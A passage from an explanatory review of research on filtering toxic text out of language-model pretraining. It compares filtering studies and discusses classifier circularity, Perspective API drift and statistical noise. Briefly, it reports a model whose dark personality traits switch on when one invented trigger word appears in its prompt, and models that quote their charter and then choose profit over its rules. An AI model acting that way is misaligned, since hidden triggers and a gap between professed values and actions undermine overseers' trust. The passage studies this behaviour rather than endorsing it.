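Next they swapped 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, for ones that favoured the opposite motive:

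| Documents in midtraining | Choices that fit the documents, ambiguous examples only | With 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

So a few tens of thousands of tokens of fine-tuning outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. But the two charter models were nearly indistinguishable in ordinary conversation. Both could still recall the charter's rules, and similar shares of their answers favored following rules over making money, although one model now usually chose money over the rules.

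Baines and colleagues varied the amount of midtraining text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that even large changes affected behaviour less than the mix of fine-tuning examples did. The type of fine-tuning also mattered. In a model with 26 billion parameters, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

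The experiment did not test hostility, and its fictional world has no connection to anything else in pretraining. A bad attitude reinforced by many billions of ordinary web tokens might be harder to override than a made-up shipping charter. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a model's disposition from what it says, whether the measure is toxicity or professed values.

### The nearest thing to a dose of bad company

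The missing experiment would not be prohibitively expensive. Tice's team estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish, so two training runs at each of six doses of hostile text would cost about $420,000. Testing Li's existing 4chan models would be cheaper, but they are so weak that their answers to complicated dilemmas might be mostly noise.

One study does combine several doses of unpleasant text with tests of personality and safety, although it started from finished chatbots. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four existing models on posts from Twitter, now X, and then briefly taught them to follow instructions again. They mixed "junk" posts with other posts in five proportions, keeping the total amount of text about the same. In their main version, junk meant short posts with more than 500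 likes, replies and shares, and the other posts were long ones with none. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is worse:

| Training | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Risk on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 39.7 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 39.3 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
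| 50% junk | 29.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 74.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 75.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 88.8 |

The last column measures how readily the model follows harmful instructions. All four measures are higher at 100% junk than at 0%, but the curves are uneven. The psychopathy score falls between 20% and 50% junk, then more than doubles. Training on posts with no junk had already raised it from 2.2 to 39.7, a bigger increase than from 0% to 100% junk, so much of the change came from the retraining itself. When the team defined junk by its content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims, the psychopathy score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 at 80% and 46.1 at 100%, which is hard to interpret as a response to the amount of junk.

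Xing and colleagues did not select posts for hostility. They included the personality test partly because earlier research suggested that ranking posts by engagement amplifies hostile emotions, but the popular posts were also much shorter than the others. The experiment therefore can't show whether hostility contributed to the result. It also differs from putting hostile text in the original pretraining data, because it added text to models that had already been trained as assistants, and that text could damage their earlier safety training.

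*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions for the trait "evil" from base-model checkpoints at 15 points in pretraining and adds each to the activations of a finished version of OLMo 3. Directions from before about 3 trillion tokens mostly had small or statistically uncertain effects on how evil a judge rated the finished model's answers, but every direction from then on raised the rating significantly. A direction for sycophancy already worked at 210 billion tokens. So a base model learns something that can push a finished assistant towards malice, but the experiment doesn't show which texts it learned this from, because every checkpoint comes from the same training data.

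*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a model whose disposition depends on whether its system prompt contains one invented word. Without the word, the model scores low on all three dark traits in TRAIT. With it, all three rise to near the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fall. A personality test run without the word would not have shown this difference. Control tokens have a similar effect on toxic wording, since the same model can give either kind of answer depending on its prompt.

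## Why do the studies disagree about whether filtering makes models safer?

The main papers give contradictory advice in their conclusions. Li and colleagues claim to have settled the question in favour of keeping toxic text. *Safety Pretraining* lists a filter, applied to 600 billion tokens, as its first contribution. Longpre and colleagues say that no single policy suits every developer. Much of the conflict comes from comparing studies that changed different text and measured different behaviour at different stages of training.

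The last column of this table gives the effect of training on less of the unwanted text.

| Study | Model and training text | Unit and range of dose | What replaced the removed text | Outcome and stage | Effect of less unwanted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters, 300,000 steps | Documents: 85%, 57% or 22% kept | Same number of steps on the rest | Toxic wording, base model | Less toxic (0.87 to 0.41 on toxic prompts) |
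| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million, 3.32 billion tokens | Documents, with a very strict threshold | Repeats of the rest | Toxic wording, base model | Less toxic, though labelling did better |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion, fixed number of steps | Documents: 2% to 39% of C4 removed | Same number of steps on the rest | Toxic wording, base model; other skills after fine-tuning | Less toxic (41.8% to 19.8% on non-toxic prompts), worse at recognising abuse and answering questions |
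| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 0.36 to 8.3 billion, up to 300 billion tokens | Samples of 2,000 tokens: the most toxic 4.1% removed | As many non-toxic samples | Toxic wording, base model | Less toxic (0.35 to 0.28) |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion, 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens | Tokens by source: 0% to 25% from 4chan | Nothing removed; 4chan text added | Toxic wording, before and after detoxification | Less toxic before (41 against 50), more toxic after DPO (39 against 27) |
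| *Safety Pretraining* | 1.7 billion, 600 billion tokens filtered | Documents scored 0 to 5: all kept, or only those at 0 | Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, except in the purely filtered version | Compliance with harmful requests, after mathematics fine-tuning | Filter alone: less safe (38.8% to 43.8%). Full package: about 8% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, 550 billion tokens | Documents with listed biology terms: about 8.4% removed | Repeats of some of the rest | Dangerous knowledge, after hostile fine-tuning | Much less knowledge |
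| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion, 550 billion tokens | Documents about AI: 9.3% removed | Repeats of the rest | Misaligned choices, before and after post-training | Fewer (45% to 31% before, 35% to 31% after) |

### Different outcomes at different stages

All five teams that measured toxic wording in a base model found less of it when the training data contained less toxic text. The studies disagree about what happens after the base-model stage and about other kinds of behaviour.

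In Li's experiments, the clean model was less toxic than the 10% model before detoxification and more toxic after it. A developer who releases base models could therefore reasonably filter out toxic data, while one who releases chatbots could reasonably keep some. Longpre's team measured toxic writing only before fine-tuning, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Li's finding about what happens afterwards.

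A model that hasn't learned to refuse may write politely and still help with something harmful. The purely filtered model in *Safety Pretraining* could therefore do badly on a test of compliance with harmful requests, while filtered models in other studies did well on tests of wording.

The gains in *Safety Pretraining* came from the rewritten pages, refusals, moral lessons and tags that the team added, so they don't fit well with a case for either filtering or exposure to toxic content. The paper can still be read both ways. Its abstract describes the filter first and ends with the fall in attack success rate, which makes the fall look like a result of filtering, while *Alignment Pretraining* cites the same work in favour of exposure.

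Even studies of toxic wording can disagree because of the prompts they use. Li's team trained two baseline models with the labelling methods of Prabhumoye's team. Labelling roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, from 41.4 to between 19 and 22, but barely changed it on RealToxicityPrompts (31.2 to between 28 and 30). Prabhumoye's team had cut toxicity probability by more than two thirds on the same RealToxicityPrompts in their largest model. Li's team may have had too little toxic text to label, if they used plain C4 for these baselines, and the two teams also summarised the scores differently.

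### Doses that hardly overlap

Welbl's team removed toxic text from C4, while Li's team added toxic text to it. The unfiltered model in Welbl's study therefore corresponds to the "clean" model in Li's, and the amounts of toxic text tested in the two studies overlap only at that point. The results don't contradict each other, because removing toxic text from C4 could make a base model more polite while adding 4chan posts to C4 could make a model easier to correct.

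Perspective gave 24% of the documents in Longpre's version of C4 a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. But those documents include novels and long articles with a few passages of strong language, and a model probably learns something different from them than from the same amount of posts on a notorious forum.

The share of hostile text in ordinary web text falls between zero and 5%, the smallest addition Li tested. Prabhumoye's experiment covers this range, but it didn't include the later detoxification that Li's result depended on.

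### What else leaves with the toxic text

Removing toxic documents also changes the subjects, style and dialects in the training data, and those changes alone can affect how toxic a model's writing is. Longpre's team showed this by leaving out one source at a time from the Pile. Here, "toxic writing" is the team's combined measure, and "recognition" is the average relative change in scores on the four tests of spotting abuse.

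| Source left out | Share of the Pile | Toxic writing | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |

Common Crawl is almost four times the size of the books collection, but leaving it out reduced toxic writing only a third as much as leaving out the books. The effect of a filter therefore depends on which sources it removes text from.

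Experiments that add text have the same problem, since 4chan posts add a style of writing as well as hostility. Classifiers also flag some dialects more often than others, so two filters that delete the same share of a corpus can leave quite different mixes of English dialects.

### When one classifier sorts the data and grades the model

If a team uses the same classifier to filter the training data and grade the model, the classifier's mistakes can count as improvements. For example, a model trained on data filtered with Perspective sees fewer of the harmless sentences that Perspective rates as too toxic, so it generates fewer of them and its toxicity score falls. The veiled insults that Perspective misses stay in the training data and the model's output, and Perspective misses them again when it grades the model.

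Here is an invented example, for 1,000 texts from a model before and after filtering:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless but flagged | 20 | 5 |
| Toxic but missed | 20 | 20 |
| Toxic according to the classifier | 60 | 25 |
| Actually toxic | 60 | 40 |

The classifier reports a fall of 58%, but the true fall is 33%.

Researchers often use the same tool to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Hartmann's team argue that an error introduced by the filter goes unnoticed when the same tool grades the model.

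Some studies in the table are more exposed to this problem than others. Welbl's team chose Perspective for filtering because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation", which almost guarantees a flattering result. They were more careful when filtering the model's output, for which they used a separate classifier. Korbak's team used Detoxify both to label the training text and to grade the models. They also used those grades to help choose the thresholds, so the reported scores probably favour the methods a little. Li's team chose their toxic text by its source, not its score, so Perspective's grades are a more independent check in their experiment, although they had no second judge.

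#### A second classifier

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Detoxify is free and anyone can keep a copy, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's own public competitions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation also warns that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Agreement between Perspective and Detoxify is thus only weak evidence that both are right.

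Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so they don't share Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. But their scores depend on whoever wrote the policy, and researchers would have to publish it along with the scores.

#### Human ratings

People can catch both kinds of mistake. In Welbl's study, human raters confirmed that filtering reduces toxicity, but they corrected one of Perspective's findings about dialect. When the team prompted the unfiltered model with tweets, Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 0.72 for prompts in African American English and 0.59 for prompts in the dialect closer to white American usage. Human raters found about the same level of toxicity in the model's replies to both dialects.

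Human ratings are noisy too. Agreement among Welbl's raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A study with only 300 texts per model can detect large differences between models but not small ones. Because the team chose many texts with high Perspective scores, the study was also better suited to finding harmless texts that Perspective had scored as toxic than insults it had missed.

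#### What a score of 0.5 means

Hartmann's team dispute the usual description of Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities. They say that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and web text is nothing like that. If a score s is a probability for such a balanced collection, then for a corpus with a toxic share d the probability becomes

p = sd / [sd + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

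If 2% of the text is toxic, a score of 0.5 means a 2% chance that a page is toxic, and a score of 0.9 means about 16%. Most of the pages a filter deletes at either threshold would then be harmless. This is a rough calculation, because web pages differ from online comments in other ways too, but it would help explain why filters remove so much ordinary text.

Hartmann's team also report that Perspective reads only the first 501 characters of its input. A filter that submits whole web pages would then score most of them on their opening paragraph alone. If the worst passages of Prabhumoye's long document came later, that would explain why it scored lower as a whole than as an average of its pieces. The limit could also explain some of the forty-fold gap between Welbl's and Longpre's estimates of how much of C4 is toxic, if one team submitted whole pages and the other split them.

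### Perspective scores from different years

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective several times without always telling its users, so the same text can get different scores in different years. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman's team had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (they report 49%). Only 232 prompts had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

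Many of the changes were corrections. In 2020 Perspective had given 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.84 to one that begins "Arthropods are invertebrate animals". The new version scored them 0.01 and 0.11. Several crude expressions that the old version had missed now scored above 0.5.

Drift can also change how methods rank. HELM, a public benchmark run from Stanford, had been adding models for about six months and kept each model's original toxicity scores. When Pozzobon's team rescored the text from all 37 models, the measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The published toxicity of one detoxification method fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, although its text had not changed.

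The prompts also distort the results, because most researchers still divide them into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores. By the newer standard, almost half of the "toxic" prompts are harmless, so a model that continues them harmlessly looks better than it should. When Pozzobon's team rescored the prompts along with the continuations, the models' measured toxicity on toxic prompts went up.

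Comparing scores within one study is more reliable than comparing them between studies, provided that the team scored everything at about the same time. Longpre's team say they did most of their scoring within a short period. Welbl's team copied their GPT-2 figures from Gehman's 2020 paper, so part of the gap between GPT-2 and their own C4 model may be due to changes in Perspective.

Drift in Perspective API scores doesn't explain why Longpre's team found so much more toxic text in C4 than Welbl's team did. Later versions of the API gave lower scores on the sentences that Pozzobon's team tested, so drift would probably have made Longpre's later study find less toxic text.

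Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these measurements, because Jigsaw will keep Perspective in service only until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann's team have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare new classifiers with the old one, but text that models write after the shutdown can't be given a Perspective score. Anyone who repeats Welbl's or Longpre's experiment after that will have to score both the old and new models with another classifier, which is possible only if the original teams kept the models or their output.

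### Small models and few runs

Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points will differ a little, so a gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model may be partly due to chance. Longpre's team ran each experiment once because of the cost, and *Alignment Pretraining* also used single runs. Li's team ran each experiment twice.

Longpre's experiments with the Pile give some idea of how noisy the measurements are. Removing social media text, 1.2% of the collection, lowered toxicity probability from 88.9% to 85.4% on toxic prompts but raised it from 45.4% to 47.2% on non-toxic prompts. Removing legal documents, academic papers, medical papers or code, which presumably contain little abuse, changed the two figures by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Differences of two or three points between filters therefore mean little. The 22-point drop with the strictest filter on C4 is far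 too large to be noise of this kind.

A second run helps less than one might hope. Suppose that two conditions have n runs each and that s is the spread between repeated runs, estimated from the data. The gap between the averages is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds

t · s · √(2/n)

where t comes from Student's distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. With two runs each, t is 4.30 and the gap must exceed 4.3 times the spread. With five runs each, t is 2.31 and a gap of about 1.5 times the spread is enough. The large effects in the table are probably safe by this standard. Some of the results that people argue over, such as the five-point rise with pure filtering in *Safety Pretraining*, may not be.

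#### Would larger models behave differently?

The models in the table have between 0.1 and 8.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. The most direct evidence about size comes from Prabhumoye's team, who applied the same filter to models of different sizes. Filtering lowered toxicity probability from 0.36 to 0.29 at 357 million parameters and from 0.35 to 0.28 at 8.3 billion, so making the model 23 times as large hardly changed the effect. Labelling worked somewhat better in the larger model, where toxicity probability was 0.11, compared with 0.15 in the smaller one.

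Those figures describe base models, and size may matter more after fine-tuning. Korbak's team cite several studies in which larger models were more resistant to forgetting their training data. Longpre's team found something similar for the age of the data. When the pretraining text and the test were one year apart, their 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about five times as much performance as their 20-million-parameter model, even though they had fine-tuned both on up-to-date examples. If toxicity follows the same pattern, the choice of pretraining text would have a more lasting effect on large models than these experiments suggest.

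It is also unclear whether the effect of filtering depends on the amount of toxic text left or on its share of the training data. Li's team used at most about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text. Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens. If a strict filter left only 0.1% of those toxic, the model would still be trained on about 24 billion toxic tokens, more than four times as many as in Li's experiment. Merullo's work on facts suggests that models form a clean representation of something after a certain number of examples. If that also holds for toxicity, a large developer can filter heavily and still leave enough examples for the model to recognise abuse. If the share matters instead, heavy filtering could cause the problem that Li's team describe. Training models on corpora of very different sizes, with the same percentages of toxic text, would show which matters.
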